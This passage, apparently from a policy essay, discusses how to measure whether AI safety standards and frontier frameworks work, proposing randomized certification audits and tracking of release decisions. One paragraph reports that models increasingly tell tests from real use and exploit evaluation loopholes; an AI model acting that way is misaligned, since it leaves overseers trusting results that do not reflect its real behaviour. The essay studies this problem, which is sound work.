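Suppose ten frontier developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and five of them adopt a standard that halves their risk. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe would be 78% among the five that adopted the standard and 60% among the five that didn't. The chance of no catastrophe in either group would be 47%. Ten years without a catastrophe among the adopters would therefore be almost no evidence that the standard worked. Researchers who study thousands of chemical plants can wait for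 enough accidents to make a comparison, but nobody would want to wait for enough AI catastrophes to do the same.

Researchers can instead count smaller events, such as thefts of model weights, AI agents entering systems without permission, or outside testers getting past a safeguard. These counts are useful, but a company may become good at preventing small incidents without reducing the chance of a very large one, particularly if the two have different causes.

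Tests of the models themselves are also becoming less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better during tests, a standard could appear to reduce risk when it has only improved test results.

The industries also differ in size. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier frameworks, and they differ in money, staff, customers and attitudes to risk. With so few companies, it is nearly impossible to tell whether Anthropic's framework made it more careful or whether it adopted one because it was already more careful.

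### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could find out whether certificates change what ordinary companies do. Hundreds of firms that use AI or build modest AI systems could seek ISO/IEC 42001 certificates over the next few years. A group of auditors could take firms that apply at the same time, randomly choose half to audit now, and audit the rest a year later. All the firms in the study would want the certificate, so researchers would not be comparing keen firms with indifferent ones.

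At the end of the year, assessors who didn't know which firms had certificates would examine both halves. They should measure things that the certificate is meant to improve and that a firm can't improve just by tidying its paperwork. They could report the same kind of fault to each firm and record how long it took to fix, or check whether systems launched that year treated some customers worse than others.

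If 40% of uncertified companies fixed the fault within a month and certification raised this to 60%, the study would need nearly 100 companies in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need many more if certification made a smaller difference.

The OECD could run a similar test on Hiroshima reports. It could tell a random half of the participating companies that it would verify their next answers, then verify a sample from both halves. Comparing the two groups would show whether companies that expected a check described their practices more accurately or improved them beforehand. The companies would have to agree to give verifiers access, which their present terms don't require.

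There are too few frontier developers for either design, but each makes many decisions about training and releasing models. Outside assessors with good access, like the METR staff at Anthropic, could record each decision along with the framework's requirements as they stood before the company saw its test results, the results themselves, and how much a delay would cost.

To judge whether a framework changes what a company does, assessors need cases where obeying it would be expensive. Releasing a harmless model on schedule isn't evidence either way. The framework is probably having an effect if the company repeatedly delays profitable models because they reached a threshold, but it has little effect if the company tends to reinterpret the results or rewrite the threshold when a launch is near. Assessors should also record the same decisions at developers that have no framework, such as Mistral,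 since those companies might delay just as often.
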